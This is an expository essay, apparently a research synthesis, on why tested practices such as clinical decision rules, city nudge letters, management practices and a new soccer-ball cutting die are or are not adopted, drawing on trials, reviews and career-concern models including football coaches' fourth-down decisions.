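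Missing an unstable neck fracture can leave a patient paralyzed, and missing a bleed in the brain can kill, but imaging finds important head injuries more often than important neck injuries. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, report that 0.9% of alert, stable patients at risk turn out to have a broken neck. On the trials' usable forms, imaging showed an important injury in about one neck patient in 63 and one head patient in 10. Doctors whose head scans often show an injury have more reason to distrust a rule that advises against scanning, even if the rule has never missed an important injury. Some doctors also rejected the head rule's premise that some injuries are unimportant and wanted even trivial findings on record.

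Adoption also depends on what the doctor gains from the rule. Patients with a possible neck injury may lie strapped to a board in a rigid collar for hours while they wait for an X-ray, so a doctor who clears the neck by examination frees a bed at once. With head injuries, many doctors thought that ordering a scan let them send the patient home sooner. Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013) interviewed eight doctors from the campaign hospitals for *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* and found them divided on this. One said that each head scan adds an hour or two to a patient's stay, while another spoke of ordering one to "free up a bed". The head scan rule also depends partly on how alert the patient is two hours after the injury, which is a long time in a crowded department.

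Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The two that best fit the numbers are the lack of room to improve and the time a scan seems to save. Both would have been visible before the trial began.

### Programs that did reduce head scans

Kaiser Permanente, an American health plan that runs its own hospitals, introduced the same head rule at 13 community emergency departments in Southern California in 2014 and 2015. Kaiser Permanente's *Emergency Department intervention for head trauma reduces CT use* reports a 5.3% reduction in scanning, with a fall at 12 of the 13 sites. The raw counts in Yee's *Canadian head CT rule reduces unnecessary exams* are 9,758 scans in 28,751 visits before the program and 4,875 in 16,196 afterward, a fall from 34% to 30%, or nearer four percentage points. *Implementation of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Sharp, Huang and colleagues, 2017) calls the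 reduction modest. It also reports that the share of scans showing an injury rose by 2.3 points, as you would expect if doctors were ordering fewer of the less useful scans.

Kaiser's clinical leaders endorsed the rule, and doctors took an online course. A prompt in the electronic health record advised against ordering a scan when the rule didn't support one. In Canada, doctors had to explain each request on a form, and colleagues in radiology had to enforce this. Kaiser also had more to gain, since its researchers had found that about a third of its head-injury scans were avoidable. However, the program had no control hospitals, so some of the fall in scans may have had other causes.

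*A Quality Improvement Campaign Reduces Head and Cervical Spine Imaging* (Luke, Kubick and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program in Cincinnati that made its software optional. The team first surveyed doctors at two emergency departments about why they ordered scans, then matched a measure to each reason. Doctors who felt pressed by patients got handouts to go through with those patients. Every quarter, each doctor received a private report comparing their scanning with that of anonymous colleagues. Head scans for low-risk injuries fell from 5.00 to 4.01 per 100 emergency patients at the academic hospital and from 6.64 to 5.12 at the community hospital. Neck scans fell by 16% and 19%. Each year, the campaign cost about $20,000 and avoided an estimated 1,848 scans.

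This program had no control group either. The fall came a year earlier at the community hospital than at the academic one, and Luke and colleagues think doctors there may have reacted to the announcement that they would be watched. They doubt that this reaction would have lasted on its own. To check safety, they reviewed patients who came back within 72 hours and needed admission, and found no dangerous missed injuries.

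### What gets in a doctor's way

The obstacles in these hospitals fit a scheme from Cabana and colleagues' *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines?*, which sorts the obstacles in earlier surveys into seven kinds. Two concern what doctors know, four concern their attitudes, and the last covers outside circumstances that stop a willing doctor from following a guideline.

| Barrier | Surveys | Doctors reporting it, median (range) |
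|---|---|---|
| Unaware that the guideline exists | 46 | 54.5% (1–84%) |
| Unfamiliar with its content | 31 | 56.5% (0–89%) |
| Disagree with it | 33 | no median given (1–91%) |
| Doubt they can carry it out | 19 | 13% (1–65%) |
| Doubt it will produce the result | 8 | 26% (8–90%) |
| Habit | 14 | 42% (23–66%) |
| Outside obstacles, such as lack of time, patients' wishes or fear of lawsuits | 34 | no median given |

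The share of doctors unaware of a guideline ranged from 1% to 84% depending on the guideline, so the ranges are more informative than the medians. The surveys covered different guidelines and different doctors, so the table can't be used to rank the barriers, and Cabana and colleagues warn that a remedy that works in one place may fail where the barrier is different. They also found that doctors object more readily to guidelines in general than to specific ones. At least 10% of respondents objected in 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 about specific guidelines.

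The eight doctors whom Curran and colleagues interviewed generally knew and accepted the head rule, but had difficulty applying it. Seven called the evidence strong, and six regarded the rule as a professional standard. All eight talked about how hard or easy the criteria were to remember. Four found some of the criteria unclear, especially what counts as a dangerous cause, and four treated them as flexible. Five said an anxious patient could sway them, whereas doctors in the neck trial recorded only two cases of a patient insisting on an X-ray.

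Teaching sessions and articles mostly provide knowledge, which these doctors already had. The form showed them the criteria only when they were already requesting a scan, and Curran and colleagues suspect that some doctors used the rule to justify a decision they had already made. Eight of the 150 doctors volunteered, and three of the eight had led the trial at their own hospitals, so this group probably favors the rule more than the other doctors do.

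Familiarity and simplicity seem to help. The same team's Ottawa Ankle Rules, which tell doctors when to X-ray an ankle, have become routine. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute (OHRI), where the team works, says nearly 90% of Canadian physicians use them. In the rules' own trial, doctors followed them 95% of the time. But that campaign was more expensive, and a missed ankle fracture is seldom a disaster, so it's hard to say how much of the success is due to the rules themselves.

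### Which methods work, and by how much

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent review for this kind of problem. It covers 140 randomized trials of attempts to stop doctors from giving care of little or no value, and pools those that were similar enough. "Audit and feedback" means measuring what doctors do and showing them the results.

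| Method, compared with no campaign | Trials | Change in low-value care (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating patients | 4 | −16% (−51% to +21%) | Low |
| Educating doctors, with decision support | 4 | −16% (−55% to +37%) | Very low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
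| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients, with decision support | 3 | −31% (−56% to +3%) | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

Only education combined with audit and feedback has reasonably firm support. Adding patient education may do more, which makes sense if patients are asking for the scan or the pill, but those trials are weaker. The Canadian campaigns most resemble education with decision support, for which the estimate ranges from a cut of more than half to an increase of a third. One success and one failure from the same package are consistent with that range. More than half of the 140 trials were about antibiotics and only 17 were about imaging, and all took place in primary care, so the percentages may not apply to emergency departments.

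*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 trials of that method for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Among the outcomes the review could compare, the median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the outcomes gained nothing or got worse. The weighted average was higher, at 6.2 points, so the neck campaign's 14.5 points is an unusually good result. The 23% reduction above is relative, which makes it closer to the 6.2-point average than it looks. If 30% of patients receive a needless treatment, cutting that by 23% spares about seven patients in every hundred.

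Reviews of other methods and settings are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for digital health implementation in chronic disease care* reports an average gain of about two percentage points. In *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, Ivanova, Deurloo and Lanting (2026) examined 13 earlier reviews and found that education was the most common method but had inconsistent results. The evidence on whether combining methods helps was mixed.

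Getting doctors to use a rule may not produce its intended result. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules*, found 22 studies, only five of them randomized. In one randomized trial, at an urgent care center in Boston, pop-up reminders raised recorded use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93%, but ankle X-rays may have increased as well. Measuring only recorded use would have made the reminders look successful.

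How the feedback is given also matters. Ivers and colleagues found larger gains when the feedback described the individual doctor instead of the team, compared that doctor with the best performers instead of the average, and included a specific plan. Involving a respected local colleague also helped. Doctors who started furthest from good practice improved most, so campaigns that begin where little is left to improve, as the head trial did, are likely to achieve less. The reviewers were surprised to find that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains.

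## What decides whether a tested practice spreads through organizations?

The Canadian campaigns asked doctors to accept a rule that someone else had built. An organization that tests a practice on its own clients should find the results easier to act on. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran such tests with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit". A nudge is a small change in wording or presentation meant to influence behavior without altering prices or rules. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) examined what the cities did with the results of 73 randomized trials.

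In one trial, a city sent people with unpaid traffic fines either its usual letter or a simpler one, and compared how many in each group paid within three months. Other trials tested nudges to get police applicants to turn up for an exam or households to claim a tax deduction. On average, the nudges raised the outcome by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

Few tested practices are easier to adopt than these. The changes cost little, the staff who would use them had helped design them, and the cities' legal and communications teams had given input before the trial began. Each city got a short, nontechnical report and a presentation. Years later, staff recalled the results correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered them.

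The researchers spent a year contacting the 67 departments involved, asking for the current letter or email and comparing it with the versions in the trial. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it at any time since the trial, even if it had later stopped. Even by this standard, which is looser than requiring regular use, the cities adopted a nudge in only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. DellaVigna and colleagues also compiled adoption rates from other studies, which ranged from none of ten sites of an American car-rental firm to 14% of Pakistani soccer-ball makers and 54% of 633 Chinese policy experiments. Each study defined adoption differently, so it is hard to say whether 27% is high or low.

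### What the experts expected

Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics, nudge-unit staff and government workers, to predict the results. The counts below come from a brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) with the same title as the article.

| Trials | Predicted adoption | Observed adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 27% (20 of 73) |
| Nudge had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
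| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Trial changed a letter or message the city already sent | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Trial created a new letter or message | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |

The forecasters came close on the overall adoption rate but greatly overestimated how much a trial's success affected adoption. They expected cities to adopt a clear success about four times as often as a failure, but the actual difference was five percentage points. The size of the effect may have mattered somewhat more. Cities adopted 17% of the nudges in the bottom third by effect and 38% of those in the top third, but with about 24 trials in each third, this difference could be due to chance. Cities also adopted 33% of nudges when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, compared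 with 19% when no one was, though this could also be chance.

Why would a city keep wording that had done no good? Some officials probably thought the new version was clearer and kept it for that reason. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a standard model of how a trial should change someone's mind:

belief afterward = (1 − w) × belief before + w × trial result

The weight w is σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²), where σ₀ is how unsure the officials were beforehand and σₛ is the error in the trial's estimate. Officials who are already confident give a new result little weight. The cities' choices fit a weight of 0.13 for the median trial. At that weight, officials who expected a nudge to add 0.4 percentage points would expect about 0.6 after a trial found that it added 2. These figures are rough because the estimate of the officials' starting belief has a large margin of error. A version of the model in which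 officials completely ignored the results fitted the data even better.

### Inertia or cost?

By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the letter before the trial. The forecasters expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55. Government workers came closer than the researchers but still predicted only 22 points. About a third of the forecasters had mentioned something like inertia when asked why cities fail to adopt, but their predictions on this point were no better than anyone else's.

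Splitting the trials by both the type of letter and the result changes the picture of how little evidence mattered. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Clear benefit | No clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing letter or message | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| New letter or message | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

When cities were already sending a letter, they adopted nearly every change that had clearly succeeded in a trial. With new letters, a clear success didn't make adoption more likely, and cities dropped two letters that had moved the outcome by more than 20 percentage points. The top row covers only 21 trials, so its difference could still be due to chance.

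The gap was nearly the same for emails and text messages, which cost almost nothing to send. This suggests that it doesn't arise because cities have already budgeted for existing letters but must find money to print and post new ones. The gap could also arise because departments that already write to residents are better run. DellaVigna and colleagues found it just as wide when they compared trials within the same city, and it was 60 points with every available control. But only ten cities had run both kinds of trial, and departments within a city can differ too.

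Officials might also have believed more strongly in some nudges than in others, but nobody measured this. The researchers think any such difference would have weakened their result, because a city needs more enthusiasm to set up a new mailing for a trial than to reword an old one.

They settled on organizational inertia as the explanation. Adopting a nudge takes two decisions, whether to send anything and what to write. The city has already decided to send an existing letter, so staff only have to change the text. A letter created for a trial isn't part of any routine, so somebody has to decide to send it again after the trial ends. The cities' behavior fits this account well. Whenever a city did not adopt a new letter, it sent nothing at all rather than a letter with different wording. In six trials that tested several nudges, the city adopted one, and in five of those six it chose the most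 effective.

Postage can't explain this inertia, but staff time might, since someone has to compile the addresses and press send even for a free email. The researchers therefore surveyed staff responsible for 25 unadopted successes, along with 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. One official explained that if evaluation isn't part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list". These are opinions, and nobody has tested whether making adoption a priority would have kept the letters in use.

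Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, argues more cynically that cities enjoy running trials because it feels scientific and find implementation dull. This may be true of the abandoned letters, but it doesn't easily explain the nine successes out of ten that cities put into letters they already sent. Some cities also learned from trials in ways the main count doesn't include. In 22% of cases, they reported using a similar nudge elsewhere or running further trials of their own, more often after a statistically significant result.

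If the effects lasted, the nudges that cities adopted improved outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points across all the trials. Adopting every nudge with a positive effect would have improved them by 2.70 points. Nearly all of this gap came from new letters.

Evidence from other settings suggests the same pattern but isn't conclusive. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 41 innovations funded by the US foreign-aid agency, in which those using an existing distribution network were three times as likely as the others to reach a very large number of people, but they were probably also cheaper to expand. In Brazil, researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on tax reminder letters. A reanalysis suggests that the session did more to change letters in cities that already sent them, but another interpretation fits the data about as well.

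### The qualities of the practice itself

Research on diffusion, the spread of a new practice, has usually started with the qualities of the practice itself. The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), combined studies of farmers, doctors and others, and eventually settled on five qualities that speed adoption. People take up a practice sooner if they see it as better than what they do now (relative advantage), if it fits their habits and values (compatibility), if it is simple, if they can try it on a small scale, and if they can see it working for others.

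The city trials are a hard test of this list, because every nudge was simple and every city had already tried it, yet this was evidently not enough to ensure adoption. Measured advantage predicted adoption poorly, but compatibility, in the narrow sense of fitting an existing mailing, predicted it well. Rogers wrote about the advantage people perceive, which can differ from the one a trial measures. Misperception probably doesn't explain the dropped letters, though, because the officials who remembered their trials mostly had the results right.

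A better explanation is that much of the early research studied people who could decide for themselves. A farmer convinced of a new seed's value can plant it, while a city analyst convinced that a new letter works better has to persuade whoever controls the mailing. Rogers's list fits football better, where going for it on fourth down was easy to try but the benefit was hard to see.

### Copying other organizations

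Rogers's list does little to explain why organizations take up a practice without knowing whether it works. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field grow alike, even as each tries to change for the better. Powell had noticed similar conformity among students, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. Before job interviews, colorfully dressed students were changing into muted business clothes in the bathrooms.

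DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures on organizations. Coercive pressure comes from those an organization depends on, such as a government that makes funding conditional on a procedure. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same schools and carry them from job to job. Mimetic pressure leads an organization to copy others when it is unsure what to do. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be strongest where goals are vague or nobody understands well how methods produce results.

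A hospital that can't evaluate a program itself may reasonably copy a hundred others, assuming they had good reasons to adopt it. But if ninety of them were copying the first ten, the hundred adoptions provide little more evidence than the first ten did, and the program can keep spreading whether or not it works.

In *Customization Or Conformity*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) tested this idea on more than 2,700 US hospitals. The practice was total quality management, a program for finding and removing the causes of errors throughout an organization. The researchers used surveys and records to measure how closely each hospital's program matched the standard form, and compared this with when the hospital adopted it. Early adopters fitted the program to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones took the standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning that outsiders whose approval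 they needed regarded them as properly run.

Links between hospitals had opposite effects on early and late adopters. AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity* gives the hypothesis that an early adopter with many allied hospitals already using the program would depart further from the standard version, while a late adopter with many such allies would follow it more closely. The study supported this, as well as the prediction that hospitals conforming more closely would be less efficient. Apparently, early adopters learned from their allies how to adapt the program, while late adopters learned what a proper program was supposed to look like.

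Nobody assigned hospitals to adopt early or late, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Late adopters may be badly run for other reasons, which could explain some of the difference in efficiency. *The Sequence of Isomorphism* (2021), a later comparison of universities and hospitals, asked organizations why they had introduced quality management. Early adopters were more likely to give practical reasons, and late adopters were more likely to cite what was expected of them. Self-reported motives are weak evidence, but few managers like to admit copying, and that reluctance would tend to make the difference look smaller.

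The city trials show little sign of this kind of copying. Each city had its own trial result, and few outsiders would notice whether the city had revised a letter about traffic fines. Copying should matter more for practices that are prominent and hard to evaluate.

### Adoption on paper

When outsiders reward an organization for having a practice but can't easily check its daily work, it can collect the reward without changing the work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan made this argument in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which holds that many formal structures, such as departments, plans and written procedures, exist because regulators, funders or the public expect them. These structures often conflict with what the work requires, so organizations keep them separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a hospital can open a quality office to satisfy its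 inspectors while its wards go on as before. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who run the office may believe in it completely.

Westphal and colleagues' late adopters are only partial evidence for this, because a hospital that copies a standard program may still be carrying it out. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* describes how Mark Zbaracki looked more directly at what people did, using in-depth interviews in several organizations to separate talk about quality programs from practice. In his 1998 article, Zbaracki argued that managers took up other companies' success stories, built programs around them, and then passed on mainly the successes from their own experience. If so, published accounts would have overstated how well quality management worked, and the next company would have based its program on those accounts.

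Finding out whether an organization has adopted a practice only on paper requires measuring the work itself, whether the subject is a hospital's quality program or an AI lab's published commitments. At the urgent care center in Boston, records showed doctors using the ankle rules far more often after pop-up reminders began, but ankle X-rays did not clearly fall. The city trials allow a similar check because a program called What Works Cities certifies some local governments as "data-driven" and well managed. Certified cities adopted the nudge in 30% of their trials (roughly 13 of 44), and uncertified cities in 24% (roughly 7 of 29). The numbers are small and certification covers much more than letters, but nothing in this comparison supports treating certification as evidence that a city will act on its own results.

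### What the Indian mills had not known

The cities had the evidence but lacked a routine for using it, while textile firms in India had a more basic problem. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that did not get the full program. The consultants introduced 38 standard practices covering quality control, inventory, staffing and sales. Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, as quality improved and the plants held less stock. Within three years, their owners had opened more plants.

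The researchers concluded that firms had passed up such a profitable change mainly because they lacked information. Owners had never heard of some of the practices, such as setting target levels for inventory. They knew about others, including systematic quality control, but didn't believe these would pay. Some said they didn't need them because they were making money and their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. That comparison could not have revealed the problem, because the other local firms were badly managed too.

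Competition didn't correct the mistake either. Managers' time was limited, which seems to have kept the better-managed firms from growing quickly enough to drive the others out.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the mills nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?*. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. The reasons people gave most often included manager turnover and directors' lack of time, which resemble the city officials' complaint about priorities. A plant might drop a practice after losing a manager who had learned why it mattered.

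Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. A director can order a second plant to copy the first, while a rival sees the finished cloth and perhaps the price, and would have trouble telling from either that the mill now records its defects. NFL coaches could watch each other's fourth-down decisions every week and were still slow to change, so seeing the practices would probably not have been enough to get rival mills to adopt them.

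## How do pay and careers reward keeping the old rule?

The Indian mill owners passed up better practices mostly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would be profitable. In Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million soccer balls a year, researchers gave owners a better tool for free and demonstrated it, but most still didn't use it. The tool saved owners money but slowed the workers who had to use it, nearly all of whom were paid by the piece.

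### A cutting die that saved material and cost wages

A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Workers called cutters stamp the panels out of sheets of artificial leather with a die, a shaped metal blade that they position by hand under a press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes only about 8% of a sheet, but cutting pentagons wasted 20 to 24%. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* how one of them noticed a tighter layout in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that offset the pentagons, which raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to about 272.

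The die reduced a typical firm's total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. Even if firms paid their cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons, the median saving would still be $413 a month, enough to pay for the die and related equipment in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms got $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 got nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms (14%) had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. DellaVigna and colleagues compare this 14% with their cities' results. One of the other 97 firms had also made more than 1,000 balls with it. That firm, one of the largest in the city, had ordered 32 of the dies, so it evidently found them profitable. It also paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus, while more than 90% of firms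 paid only by the piece.

When the researchers asked 18 of the firms that weren't using the free die why not, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. In later tests, cutters took about 27% longer to cut a sheet of pentagons with the new die. Pentagons account for roughly a third of cutting time, so a whole ball would take at most about 9% longer to cut. A cutter earning the usual 1.5 rupees a ball would need about 0.14 rupees more per ball to keep his hourly pay, while the die saved the owner about 2 rupees. That saving was more than enough to compensate the cutter, but under the existing pay system the owner kept all of it and the cutter earned less per hour.

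### What a month's wage changed

In September 2013, the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. At each of the other 15, they did the same, but also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings. To collect the full amount, the cutter had to produce 272 pentagons from one sheet within three minutes while the owner watched. The printer had to pass a similar test, because the new layout also changed how he worked.

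Ten of the 15 firms accepted the offer, including two that were already using the die. Five of the other eight began using it within six months. In the reminder group, none of the 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die did so in that time, and one did in the following six months. The offer raised adoption by 32 percentage points, counting the firms that refused it. The sample is tiny, but no other split of these firms by the same lottery would have produced a larger gap. NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) reports that a majority adopted the die after the payments, which is true only of the eight firms that accepted and were not already using it.

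The researchers' visits showed how cutters protected their pay. At one factory, the owner believed the die gave only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter told the researchers privately that he could get 10 to 12 more, then repeated the lower figure when the owner asked. The owner had him cut a sheet, saw him produce 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and later adopted the die. At another factory, the cutter turned down the payment because he expected the owner to keep the gains afterward.

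Owners had good reason to listen to cutters, who know the tools best and usually want the same ones as owners do. In the 1990s, Sialkot's firms switched to a die that cut two pentagons at once. Both sides gained, because cutters could work faster without wasting more leather. All 14 owners who could remember said they adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. The cutters' advice became unreliable only when a tool harmed them but helped the firm.

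Of 18 owners who explained why they had not raised the rate, six said that workers would come to expect extra pay for later changes too. Others thought workers would find a raise unfair, and others had not considered one. Cutters mostly felt it was not their place to suggest a new way of paying them. Piece rates in Sialkot rarely change in any case. Ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%.

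Atkin and colleagues think it unlikely that the payment worked just by covering the cost of switching, because the sums were too small. If the known costs, including the payments, were all that had held firms back, a firm near the low end of the range would have had to face interest of about 14% a month, and most would have needed far more. Owners reported paying 9 to 25% a year. It is less clear which part of the offer mattered, because the experiment combined money with an explanation to the owner and a test in front of him. Seeing the test might have persuaded some owners even if the cutter had earned nothing from it.

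The Sialkot case also suggests that owners may lack information because the people who learn most about a new method are often the ones who will have to use it, and they may have reason to keep what they learn to themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the ignorance that Bloom and colleagues found in the Indian mills.

### Why a manager may ignore his own evidence

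A salaried manager doesn't lose pay when a new method takes longer, but he can lose his reputation for good judgment, which his next job depends on. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how this can lead a sensible manager to copy others and ignore good evidence of his own. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in the same kind of project. Some managers are able and others are not, but not even the managers know which. Employers revise their opinion of each manager after seeing his choice and the result.

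The model assumes that able managers tend to see "a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, 2011, *Reputational Herding*), while the others see unrelated noise. Two people who agree are therefore more likely to be able managers than two who disagree, even if the project fails.

Suppose half of all managers are able. The able managers all receive the same news about a project, and that news is right 80% of the time. The other managers receive news that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Manager A gets good news and invests. Manager B then gets bad news. Since B has no reason to think he is more able than A, the two pieces of news cancel out, and he gives the project a 50% chance of success.

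If B refuses to invest and the project then succeeds, employers can work out how likely he is to be able. The managers disagreed, so they can't both be able. That leaves three possibilities, each starting with a probability of one in four:

- Only B is able. A guessed right and B's news was wrong: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.025.
- Only A is able. A's news was right and B guessed wrong: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1.
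- Neither is able. A guessed right and B guessed wrong: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

The chance that B is able is 0.025 / 0.1875, or 13%. The table gives the same calculation for every case, assuming employers believe each manager acted on his own news.

| B's choice | Project succeeds | Project fails | Average, at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like A | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Refuses | 13% | 53% | 33% |

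B can expect employers to put the chance that he is able at 33% if he follows his own news and 56% if he copies A. Being wrong alone hurts his reputation far more than being wrong along with A, and being right alone helps it little, because employers know that at least one of the two managers was guessing. Employers will eventually realize that anyone in B's position would invest, so they will learn nothing from his investment and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

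This costs B's employer money. Suppose the project earns $10 million if it succeeds and loses $12 million if it fails. A's good news alone gave it a 65% chance of success, so he was right to invest. B invests at a 50% chance, even though the company should then expect to lose $1 million.

B has already taken account of everything he could learn from A's choice, so he copies A because of how he will look. In other cases, copying can be a way of learning, as when a hospital assumes that others had good reasons for adopting a program.

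Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd even when able managers don't share the same information. In the example, if able managers made their mistakes independently, B could expect a reputation of 45% whichever choice he made, but only because the project started with exactly even odds. If everyone already thought success slightly more likely, B would do better to invest, regardless of his own news.

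An established practice can stand for A's choice, and a favorable trial of a new rule for B's news. The comparison is loose because A acted on real information in the model, while a custom may have very little evidence behind it. The model also assumes that B's employer can't see B's evidence, but football owners could read the fourth-down calculations as easily as their coaches could. The model therefore fits football only if the people who hire coaches didn't know about the calculations or didn't trust them.

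In ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve*, Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball*, argued that coaches understood Romer's findings but depended on other coaches for their next job. In his view, a coach who went for it far more often than the others would imply that they had been wrong for years. Lewis doubted that fans were holding coaches back, because the crowd usually shouts for them to go for it on short fourth downs. Bill Cowher, then coach of the Pittsburgh Steelers, had said that if coaches all listened to the professor, "we may be all looking for professor jobs". He was partly joking, and what coaches tell reporters is poor evidence of their motives compared with what they do when their jobs are in danger.

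### Coaches in danger play safer

A coach who is about to lose his job would seem to have good reason to take more risks. Suppose he needs eight wins to keep it and cautious play will bring him six. A bolder strategy that brings either four or eight gives him a chance, and four wins leave him no worse off than six, since he would be fired either way. Going for it on fourth down should appeal to him even more than an ordinary gamble, because when the calculation favors it, it also raises his chance of winning.

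In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach (2018) used past records to estimate how likely a college football coach was to lose his job or win a promotion after each season, based on what people knew before it. They compared these estimates with his fourth-down choices. Coaches in more danger of losing their jobs went for it less often, and coaches with better prospects of promotion went for it more. The least secure coaches were therefore more likely to make choices that reduced their chances of winning.

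This makes sense if a coach's future depends on more than his number of wins. He may still hope to keep his job, and a failed attempt that everyone remembers could get him fired. He would then need to find work with people who have watched how he made decisions. A coach with a strong reputation can survive a conspicuous failure, because employers have other reasons to think well of him. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later model of the same problem, predicts this pattern. In the model, decision-makers with high reputations copy others less, because they trust their own information more and suffer less if it turns out to be wrong.

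Because a coach's prospects were estimated before the season, failed tries during the season can't have affected the estimate. But the estimate still depends on earlier seasons. A habitually cautious coach may win fewer games and put his job at risk, in which case his caution would have come before the threat to his job. Coaches with insecure jobs may also have weaker teams, which are less likely to gain the yards. Owens and Roach took other relevant data into account, but they did not assign job security by lottery, as the researchers in Sialkot did with the payment.

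### Or are coaches just averse to risk?

A risk-averse person will accept a somewhat worse average result in exchange for less uncertainty, so a risk-averse coach would kick too often even if his job were safe. Goff and Locke (2019), in *Revisiting Romer*, repeated Romer's analysis on NFL games from 2002 to 2013 and again found that coaches were not making the choices most likely to win. Romer had left open whether the cause was preference or error. Goff and Locke estimated how much wrong forecasts and risk aversion each contributed, and concluded that risk aversion probably explained a substantial part of the gap. Their data end before the league's rapid rise in fourth-down attempts, so the study can't explain why coaches later became less cautious.

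Sandholtz and colleagues found that NFL coaches seem to judge each option by one of its poorer outcomes, which suggests the same conclusion. On fourth and 4 at the opponent's 38-yard line, a coach who judges this way should punt. A coach who judges by more middling outcomes should try a field goal, and one who judges by the better outcomes should go for it.

A coach who fears for his reputation would produce much the same pattern. He also gives extra weight to the bad outcome, though he dreads the reaction to a failed try more than the lost yards. Sandholtz and colleagues accept that a coach's real aims may include "social conformity" along with winning. They also found that coaches took more risk in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, which is hard to explain by a single, fixed dislike of risk. Concern for reputation explains it somewhat better, if a failed try deep in a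 team's own half looks more reckless. But the kick a coach gives up there is also different, usually a punt instead of a field goal.

Some evidence suggests that coaches are cautious in general, not only about unusual decisions. Sandholtz and colleagues cite several studies that found teams pass too seldom. Passing is riskier than running with the ball, but teams pass in every game, so one more pass hardly makes a coach stand out. Sandholtz and colleagues also cite Roach and Owens's later finding that a failed fourth-down try affects a coach's decisions in the rest of the game more than a successful one does. A coach could react that way because he hates losing or because he expects to be fired after a second failure.

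The Owens and Roach result is harder to explain by a dislike of risk alone, because something must make that dislike grow as a coach's job becomes less secure. The most natural reason is that his career is at stake as well as the game. Risk aversion and career concerns then largely overlap as explanations, since a coach can dislike risk precisely because of what failure would do to his career.

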